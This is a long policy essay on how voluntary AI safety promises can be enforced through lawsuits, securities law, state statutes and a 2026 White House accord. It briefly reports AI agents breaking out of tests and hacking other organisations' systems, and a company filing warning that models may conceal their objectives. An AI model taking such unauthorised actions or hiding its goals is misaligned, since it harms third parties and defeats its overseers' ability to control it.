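Attorneys general choose which cases to bring, and they may not pursue a broken promise because they lack staff or have other priorities. A customer, an investor or someone harmed by a model can sue without waiting for them. But unlike officials, private claimants usually have to prove that the company's conduct hurt them personally, which would be difficult for most of the people AI safety promises are supposed to protect.

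### Who can sue

A claimant needs standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute, such as an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Someone who sues over a false statement usually also has to show that they acted on the statement (reliance) and suffered a loss as a result.

Suppose that Northmere advertises its outside testing, sends the laboratory a weaker model than the one it sells, and then loses control of the one it sells. A hospital that chose Northmere because of the advertisement has a good claim, since it relied on the statement and paid for something it did not get. A freight company that Northmere's agents hacked has suffered a loss, but if it never saw the advertisement, it cannot claim to have relied on it. A worried resident who read the advertisement but bought nothing has no loss that a court would recognize.

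Until 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law allowed anyone to sue on the public's behalf. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, used it to sue Nike in 1998. Critics had accused Nike of tolerating abuse and low pay in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike had responded with press releases and with letters to newspapers and universities, saying among other things that the factories obeyed local laws on wages and hours. Kasky alleged that these statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects speakers even when they get many of their facts wrong.

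In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court sided with Kasky by four votes to three. It treated Nike's statements as commercial speech because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Constitution does not protect commercial speech that is false or misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision in *Nike v. Kasky*, but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it. Nike settled that year for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories, so no court ruled on whether its statements were true.

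A safety framework fits the California test fairly well, because it describes the developer's own operations and its readers include business customers. An essay by the developer's chief executive on whether AI will end civilisation is much closer to ordinary public debate. Nike held back its next corporate responsibility report, blaming the ruling, and did not publish another until 2005. This is some evidence that liability makes companies say less, at least for a while.

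Kasky had not claimed that Nike's statements led him to buy anything. In November 2004, California's voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits under the law to people who have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money and could sue, even though the locks worked. Someone who paid for a chatbot because of what its developer said about safety testing could make the same argument in court, unless the terms of service required private arbitration. But private claimants under this law can win only refunds and court orders, and few people will sue over a monthly subscription unless thousands of others join them.

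### Definite enough to sue on

Investors can prove reliance and loss more easily. Courts generally presume that people who buy a widely traded share rely on its price, and that the price reflects what the company has said in public. If the price drops when the truth comes out, investors can use the drop to measure their loss. They still need a statement definite enough to be false, and American courts have drawn that line in a series of cases about ethics codes and mine safety.

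Hewlett-Packard publicised its standards of business conduct after a spying scandal in 2006. Four years later its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned when an investigation found that he had broken those standards, and the share price fell. In *Retail Wholesale Local 338 v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states held that shareholders could not sue over the standards. The court reasoned that a code of ethics expresses what a company hopes its staff will do, and that if investors could treat it as a factual claim, almost any misconduct would become securities fraud.

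The health insurer Cigna won a similar case two years later. Its code and annual reports had discussed the importance of obeying the law and the resources it gave to compliance. The government then suspended it from enrolling new Medicare customers over serious violations. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit dismissed the shareholders' claims. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) reported that the court called such statements "banal and vague" and held that nobody could reasonably rely on them. Another firm, Dorsey & Whitney (2019), highlighted the court's point that Cigna had also described the rules as numerous and complicated, which suggested caution about its compliance rather than confidence.

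The judges in Cigna's case distinguished it from an earlier shareholder lawsuit against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar's prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams, but the shareholders alleged that it left out serious pollution these measures were failing to prevent. The same appeals court let that lawsuit proceed in 2014.

Massey Energy's statements about safety were even more definite. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. According to Robbins Geller, a firm that represented shareholders, Massey's chief executive had told investors that the company had a better safety record than the rest of the industry and "safety programs in place that far exceed the law". Massey had also reported that its rate of injuries causing lost work days was falling every year.

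Investigators found reasons to doubt all this. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that managers had kept two sets of inspection books, an accurate one for themselves and a cleaner one for inspectors. One miner said the company paid injured men to sit in the bathhouse or stay at home so it could avoid the paperwork. Judge Irene Berger of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss the case in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012). That ruling meant only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claims. The company then settled for $265 million, according to Labaton's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*.

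Hewlett-Packard and Cigna had mostly described standards they wanted to meet, while Massey had described results it said it had already achieved. Whether an injury rate is falling can be checked. Massey's shareholders also had the findings of a government investigation before they had seen any company documents. That helped them a great deal, because Congress has barred shareholders in most such cases from demanding documents until the judge decides whether to dismiss the case. A ruling that a promise is puffery therefore often ends the case before anyone outside the company has seen the records.

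A company's statements about safety can be too vague to support a lawsuit. The coal company Peabody Energy was sued over its statements about its safety practices and about a fire in one of its mines. The judge allowed only the claims about the fire, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022). Putting a statement in a code of conduct does not always protect the company either. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* describes a later ruling that the Cigna decision had set no blanket rule for such codes. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen found that several courts had since let claims about codes proceed, and cited the jeweller Signet, which settled one case for $240 million.

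#### Two sentences from AI frameworks

OpenAI's promise to assign each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers is as definite as Massey's injury rate. xAI says it "may utilize" thresholds and procedures, which would be true even if it never used them, so an investor or customer would have almost no chance of suing successfully over that statement.

OpenAI's sentence would still be hard to sue on. A fraud claim requires a statement that was false when the company made it, and a promise meets that test only if the company did not mean to keep it. If OpenAI intended in May to assign the tiers and neglected to do so in June, it broke its promise, but the promise was not a lie. Investors suing for fraud must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, so motive matters here, though it matters little when the Federal Trade Commission brings a case. Investors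 must also show a loss, and a missing table of risk tiers is unlikely to affect the share price or lose the company a customer.

Claims about present conduct expose a company to more legal risk than promises do. Anthropic's transparency page provides a mild example, introducing a July 2026 summary of "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". One unmet commitment would not make that sentence false, because Anthropic could still be working towards it. The sentence would be false if Anthropic had done no work on a commitment, whereas xAI's sentence would not be false in the same situation. OpenAI made much plainer claims about its conduct when it gave assurances that it tested models in secure environments, which California's attorney general is now challenging.

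### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering on 18 November at $83 a share for 980 million shares, about $81 billion in total. The sale gave a very large number of people a legal interest in whether the company had described its safety work truthfully.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they read the document. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it acted carefully and in good faith. If Anthropic's share price fell by $10 because a safety statement in its filing was revealed to be false, the buyers' claims could reach $9.8 billion,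 far more than the fines under California's AI safety law.

That kind of exposure makes companies cautious. Anthropic warned in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also wrote that it might become less able to measure its models' alignment as they got better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The warnings ran to nearly 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In one, Anthropic said that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop and apply safety measures.

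An investor who has read that last warning can hardly claim surprise if it comes true. To that extent, the warnings work like hedges in a safety framework. But a company cannot warn that something might happen when it already has. Facebook's shareholders alleged that the company had warned of possible misuse of its users' data when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused them. An appeals court let those claims proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it. Anthropic avoided this problem for at least some incidents by disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

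The listing therefore led a frontier developer to give an unusually frank account of danger, in a document with far more legal weight than a blog post. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the account was still not frank enough, because the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated aligning its models as a routine problem, and downplayed both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

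Some of the positive claims in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would support an investor lawsuit better than others. On the cover page, the company called its legal structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility, which a court would probably treat as puffery. The company also stated there that a trust with no financial stake in it can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. If Anthropic had secretly agreed to ignore the trust's choices, investors could sue over that definite statement.

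However, investors' lawsuits protect investors. If Anthropic broke a safety promise to release a model early and its share price rose, shareholders would have no loss to recover, even if the release put other people at risk. The $265 million Massey settlement went to people who had bought shares, and the miners' families had to make their own claims. The threat of these lawsuits is also smaller for companies that stay private. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Until it lists, OpenAI does not face lawsuits from buyers of publicly offered shares.

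### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money, sued it in 2024 over its founding promises, claiming it had turned a charity meant to benefit humanity into a business. As a donor, he could argue that he had given money for a particular purpose and that OpenAI held it in a charitable trust. Most people who merely believed in the founding mission could not have sued to enforce it.

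Musk's lawsuit could have forced OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and he also wanted the court to remove Altman and break up the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, so there was no trust to enforce.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026). He had three years to sue. The jury did not decide who was right. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

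The dispute over timing matters for other safety promises too. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. The Daily Journal reported that the judge twice declined to settle the question herself and left it to the jury.

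Companies often abandon a promise gradually, as Musk alleges OpenAI did. A supporter who gives the company the benefit of the doubt after the first step may no longer have a claim by the final one. Suing early is also difficult when a promise covers several years, as OpenAI's computing pledge did, because the company can respond that it still has time to keep it.

The case put OpenAI's leaders under oath and gave campaigners new evidence, but the verdict did not address whether a founding promise can bind an AI developer.

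### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups rely on the same law as Kasky and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

Since Proposition 64, the nonprofits have needed to show a loss of their own. Their best precedent may be a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to countering Aetna's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A group that had redirected its staff to help people deal with rogue AI agents would have a better argument than one that had only campaigned against the companies.

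Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by quoting the companies' leaders on how dangerous AI is, and adds that "Defendants are not wrong". Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared developing AI to summoning a demon. This opening is unusual because the nonprofits bringing the suit do not accuse the companies of hiding the danger. They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance, from an amended filing published two days before they sued.

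The nonprofits want the court to accept the companies' words as true and treat them as proof that the companies knew the risks they were taking, whereas the claimant in an ordinary deception case has to show that a company's words were false. A lawyer who read these pages would advise AI executives to stop giving probabilities of disaster. If executives took that advice, legislators and the public would lose some of their best evidence of what developers believe.

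This effect has limits. The nonprofits sued Meta even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said only that superhuman AI raised "many important concerns". They also begin their case with the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July and a list of other incidents, which they could have cited even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. A company that sells shares also cannot stay silent about serious risks, because leaving one out would expose it to claims from investors.

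Courts could make candour less legally risky by treating alarming statements as they treat reassuring ones. Altman's remark about the end of the world is about as vague as a promise of AI for a brighter tomorrow, and it is more than ten years old. If judges dismissed vague reassurance as puffery but treated vague alarm as an admission, companies would have a reason to offer only reassurance. A specific warning, such as an engineer's report that a particular test environment is insecure, deserves much more weight.

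American evidence law already protects some useful conduct in this way. If a company repairs a dangerous staircase after an accident, the injured person generally cannot use the repair to prove the company was negligent, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. No similar rule covers public warnings.

The nonprofits' request to halt development at five of the world's largest AI companies creates another difficulty. California judges can decline a case under this law if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and this one clearly could. The requested order also would not hold any company to a promise.

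A customer might be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as unfair competition. The customer could argue that a developer broke the state's AI safety law by ignoring its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the AI safety law, and a court would have to decide whether this also rules out private suits for other remedies. The customer would still need to show that the breach had cost them money.

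### A company's own rules as evidence of care

If the freight company that Northmere's agents hacked sues for negligence, it does not need to have read Northmere's promises. It has to show that Northmere owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused its loss. Northmere's policies can help it show the failure to take care. If Northmere had written that it would monitor every test and switch off any agent that reached the internet, the freight company could use the policy to show that Northmere had foreseen the danger and thought the precaution practical.

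California courts have long let juries consider an employer's safety rules when deciding what due care required. The state's Supreme Court allowed this in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car. The jury does not have to accept the rules as the standard, because a company may ask its staff for more care than the law does. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking such a stricter rule is not evidence of negligence.

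The New York approach protects ambitious policies. If every broken internal rule proved negligence, a company would do best to write down only the minimum. But the New York approach also weakens the promises that go furthest beyond ordinary practice, which in AI may include most of the valuable ones. California's approach seems better suited to a field with few settled standards, because it lets a jury learn what the developer itself considered prudent when there is no long industry history to consult.

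A developer can also defend itself by showing that it followed its framework, which helps its case but does not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply them. By the same reasoning, a court could find that a developer followed its framework but that the framework was too weak.

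A plaintiff who proves carelessness may still lose, because American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In a 2019 decision about a gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court rejected claims from local businesses that had lost trade but suffered no injury or property damage. A company that spends millions investigating a break-in by an AI agent might lose for the same reason, unless it can show that the agent damaged its property.

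## Have AI companies' promises delayed legislation or prepared it?

A company that spends millions investigating a break-in by someone else's AI agent, and cannot recover the money in court, needs a legislature to change the law. Voluntary promises could prepare the way for legislation by giving bills content to borrow and sponsors something to cite, and there is good evidence since 2023 that both have happened. Promises could also displace legislation if companies and officials cite them to defeat bills. There is good evidence that they have cited promises against bills, but not that any bills failed as a result.

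### From frameworks to statutes

The quickest move from promise to rule was later reversed. When the Biden administration announced the first White House commitments in July 2023, it said it was already drafting an executive order. The order, issued on 30 October, required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their red-teaming results and their protection of model weights. The July commitments had already covered red-teaming and the protection of model weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

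California's laws have lasted longer. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million write and follow a safety protocol and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener argued that the bill would require the large laboratories to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to do.

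Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, writing that the bill's protocols resembled policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. Some companies still had no such policy, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its policy. A developer that has already paid for a safety framework also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for one.

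Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, the usual complaint about voluntary promises. Wiener replied that industry's voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Wiener then built a narrower bill around the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had appointed. Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 53 exactly a year after the veto. In the bill's findings, the legislature stated that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It therefore treated the promises as evidence that companies could meet the requirement, and the uneven reporting as the reason for a law. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would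 "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers already followed.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's Senate Bill 53.

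In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed a voluntary approach as an alternative to law. They called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the most general AI models, with no penalties at first. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the final Act includes those duties, along with a code of practice to help companies meet them. Article 56 required officials to take "international approaches" into account when they drew up the code, and by then the main one was the safety framework.

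The code, published in July 2025, retains one of the most demanding promises from Seoul. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. Meta had made the Seoul promise but refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the Act's requirements.

| Voluntary promise | Closest legal counterpart |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Senate Bill 53, the RAISE Act and, in part, the EU code |
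| Report on each significant new model (White House, 2023) | Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act |
| Stop if the risk remains intolerable (Seoul, 2024) | The EU code only |
| Bring in an independent auditor (White House accord, 2026) | Illinois's audit law, which came first |

The promises clearly supplied much of the content of these laws, and may also have limited it. American legislators turned the promise to publish a safety plan into a legal duty, but the California and New York bills both lost their bans on releasing dangerous models, which would have demanded more of companies. Governors could defend a law that required only what companies already did. But a stronger law might have failed anyway, since Newsom had already vetoed one.

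### Promises cited against bills

Companies have also cited voluntary arrangements as a reason not to legislate, or at least not in a particular place. On 29 August 2024, as California's legislature finished work on Senate Bill 1047, the federal AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models before release. Sam Altman welcomed the agreement on X, writing that "we think it's important that this happens at the national level". OpenAI had written to Wiener eight days earlier to oppose the bill on similar grounds. No federal statute required such tests, so the national alternative Altman praised was voluntary.

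In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI action plan, OpenAI suggested giving developers relief from state AI bills, of which it counted 781, in exchange for joining a voluntary partnership with the federal government. That August, in a letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which were voluntary.

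These documents best support the displacement argument, because in them OpenAI openly offers a promise in place of a rule. But they are much better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what it achieved. Newsom gave other reasons for his veto in 2024, and in 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53. Its final text lets state officials accept equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents, a small part of what OpenAI had requested. Anthropic signed the same kind of testing agreement as OpenAI in August 2024, a week after writing favourably about the bill Newsom later vetoed.

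In Britain, AI companies' promises became the basis for a planned law. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding within about a year, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. If so, the commitments did not cause the delay, but they did not prevent it either.

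### The White House accord

The most closely watched test came on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Over the summer, AI agents had repeatedly broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI.

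The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure its models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
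3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording at length. Parts of it are fairly easy to check, because an outsider can ask each company to name its auditor and the directors on its committee, and a company that cannot name them has not kept its word. It is much harder to tell whether internal controls are "robust". The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what the auditor finds. The layers also have no deadlines, unlike the Seoul promise to publish a framework, which most large developers hurried to meet.

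The accord has no penalties. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When reporters asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

Companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to, according to the Associated Press (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That summer, Illinois had also passed a law requiring outside audits, so large developers who promised to hire an auditor were partly promising to do early what one state would soon require.

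#### Finished or just begun

The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is weaker than the 2023 White House text, in which the companies treated a law as the expected next step.

People involved in the accord disagreed about what it meant. According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and treated the matter as settled. Amodei called the accord only "a start". He told reporters that the technology had very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

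Sacks can quote the text's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Amodei can quote the line about codification. The next senator to propose mandatory audits can point out that the president has signed a document in which he endorsed audits and conceded that a law might make sense. Like the governments that resisted EU enlargement, Trump would then have to explain why he opposed something he had supported in principle. But the words "over time" and "may" give him an easy reply, and earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology.

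### Did the accord stop the Warner bill?

While Trump was having lunch with the executives, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The timing alone does not show that the promise stopped the bill.

In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced legislation to make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). Under the bill, developers would have had to give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026).

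The September bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would also have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. The safety plan requirement came from the companies' own practice, so the bill, which failed on the day of the accord, drew partly on their earlier promises.

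Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators often use it to put opponents on the record when they know someone will object. The failure shows that one senator opposed the bill that day, but not how many would have voted for it.

#### What Cruz said

Roll Call reported several reasons that Cruz gave, and the accord was not among them. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, described AI as a race with China, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He also said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate's Republican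 leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published that morning before the executives met Trump, reported that the talks were already at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated, and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of the new Congress.

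The talks had stalled in a Congress nowhere near agreement. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described consensus as elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found members divided even within their own parties.

Cruz's record supports the same conclusion. In 2025 he championed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Months before the accord, Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described both him and Trump as content to let AI companies police themselves. The day after he blocked Warner, Cruz blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story's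 *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)). The accord cannot explain that objection, because none of its four layers concerns deepfakes.

Cruz would almost certainly have blocked the bill even without the accord. He had long opposed similar measures, and he seems to have objected before the White House released the accord's text. Still, his stated reasons may not have been his real ones, and he may well have known what the companies were about to sign.

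#### Where the accord may have mattered

The accord was more useful to people who had to explain Congress's inaction. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. He praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its "layers of internal and external review", but didn't say what a law should contain. Vice President JD Vance also promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

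This fits Ben Wagner's account of governments that welcome voluntary ethics because it lets them show they have responded to a problem. Johnson largely controls which bills reach a vote in the House, so his satisfaction matters more than an ordinary member's. He was probably not eager to regulate AI on 28 September either. But without the accord, he would have had much less to say when reporters asked him the same questions, and that discomfort is one of the few pressures on a leader who would rather do nothing.

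An accord that adds little protection can do harm even if it delays legislation only slightly. Suppose that existing promises give the public 20 units of protection, the accord raises this to 22, and a federal law would provide 90. If the chance of a law within two years is 40 per cent without the accord, expected protection is 48. If the accord lowers that chance to 38 per cent, expected protection falls to about 47.8, leaving the public slightly worse off. Nobody could detect a change that small in the chance of a law by watching the Senate for a day.

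The same reasoning limits how much the accord could have hurt Warner's request. If the bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing by unanimous consent that afternoon, the accord could have lowered that chance by at most one percentage point. A promise could do more damage in later sessions of Congress, when a law had a better chance of passing.

Some senators wanted more than Johnson was offering. Thom Tillis, a Republican, doubted that one meeting could settle how to regulate AI. He suggested finding out which "self-imposed regs" the industry could work with and developing some form of certification, possibly like the international standards for quality management. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued for it on the Senate floor by asking whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their value. He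 wanted Congress to take up the issue in the lame-duck session, or sooner if there was a catastrophe.

### After the signing

Trump had said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If this is the body he meant, the accord has a group of officials whom the companies would find hard to ignore, which the 2023 and Seoul commitments lacked. But the accord gives these officials no penalties to impose. They also serve a president who has said that the companies should police themselves, so they may not look very hard for breaches.

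The accord did not stop enforcement of existing law. The Federal Trade Commission continued the investigation it had begun that summer. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in mid-October had Republican attorneys general, who evidently did not see the president's agreement as a reason to wait.

The signatories' conduct was mixed. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after the signing. Critics of the dismissals, such as Koch and two co-authors, could cite the accord's commitment on outside evaluators. OpenAI's president had signed the accord, and it was too recent for the company to plausibly call it out of date.

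On 15 October Anthropic announced access for METR, the kind of evaluator the companies had agreed in the accord to bring in. The timing fits the accord, but other causes are plausible. METR had already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, and Altman had promised evaluators more access to OpenAI before the signing. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and had good reason to show investors that outsiders were checking its work. The accord may have brought the announcement forward, but Anthropic might well have made it anyway.

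#### The campaigners kept asking

In the economic model of pre-emption, companies prevent a law by promising just enough that campaigners give up, but campaigners were still pressing for binding rules in 2026. On 16 September, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), they called recent voluntary commitments to transparency "a step forward" but said that these reached "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

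The groups treated the promises as evidence of what companies could do and the promises' limits as the reason for a law, much as California's legislature had. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, signed their letter as an individual. The groups also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following their own commitments, so the promises had given campaigners another grievance.

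The letter came before the accord, so it cannot show how people reacted to it. But the accord clearly did not satisfy two of the letter's signatories, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, which joined the lawsuit of 12 November that asks a court to block further frontier development.

These campaigners are professionals with staff and funding, and promises may have more effect on people who pay less attention. But in the survey experiments on environmental programmes, even activists became less interested in strict regulation when companies offered a voluntary alternative. AI campaigners may have reacted differently because they had just seen from the summer's break-ins how little the existing promises guaranteed.

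### What displacement would look like

The clearest evidence of delay would be a bill that had the votes to pass and lost them because of a promise. Suppose 60 senators publicly support mandatory testing. The companies then sign a pledge, and the next day eight of those senators withdraw their support, saying the pledge has made the bill unnecessary. If nothing else had changed, it would be hard to attribute the withdrawals to anything but the pledge. Company documents showing that lobbyists timed the pledge to win over those eight would strengthen the case.

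Nothing on the public record of 29 September comes close to showing that a promise delayed legislation. Warner's bill was so new that it had no number, and there was no scheduled vote for the accord to disrupt. The earlier cases don't offer a good example either. Senate Bill 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature before the governor vetoed it, and he justified the veto on other grounds.

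Displacement can also happen earlier, when nobody drafts a bill or a leader quietly decides not to hold a vote. Outsiders would see very little of this. But promises probably had not stopped senators from drafting bills in September 2026. On 15 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Nine days later, two Democrats and two Republicans proposed disclosure requirements for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). On the day of the accord, Hawley published an article calling for mandatory testing before release.

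If companies' promises are delaying federal law, they are probably doing so through the few leaders who decide which bills get a vote. Johnson's remarks are the best evidence of this so far. Internal messages from his office or the White House might show whether the accord changed anyone's plans or only served as an excuse, but such records seldom become public while they could still affect a bill.

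Writing a promise into federal law could also weaken the law overall. Cruz wants federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and Congress could adopt the accord's four steps, which the industry has already accepted. In its letter, the coalition warned against eliminating strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". If Congress enacted the four steps as they stand and overrode state rules on the same subject, companies would be legally required to hire an auditor. But California could no longer make them publish and follow a safety framework, and they could keep the auditor's findings to themselves.
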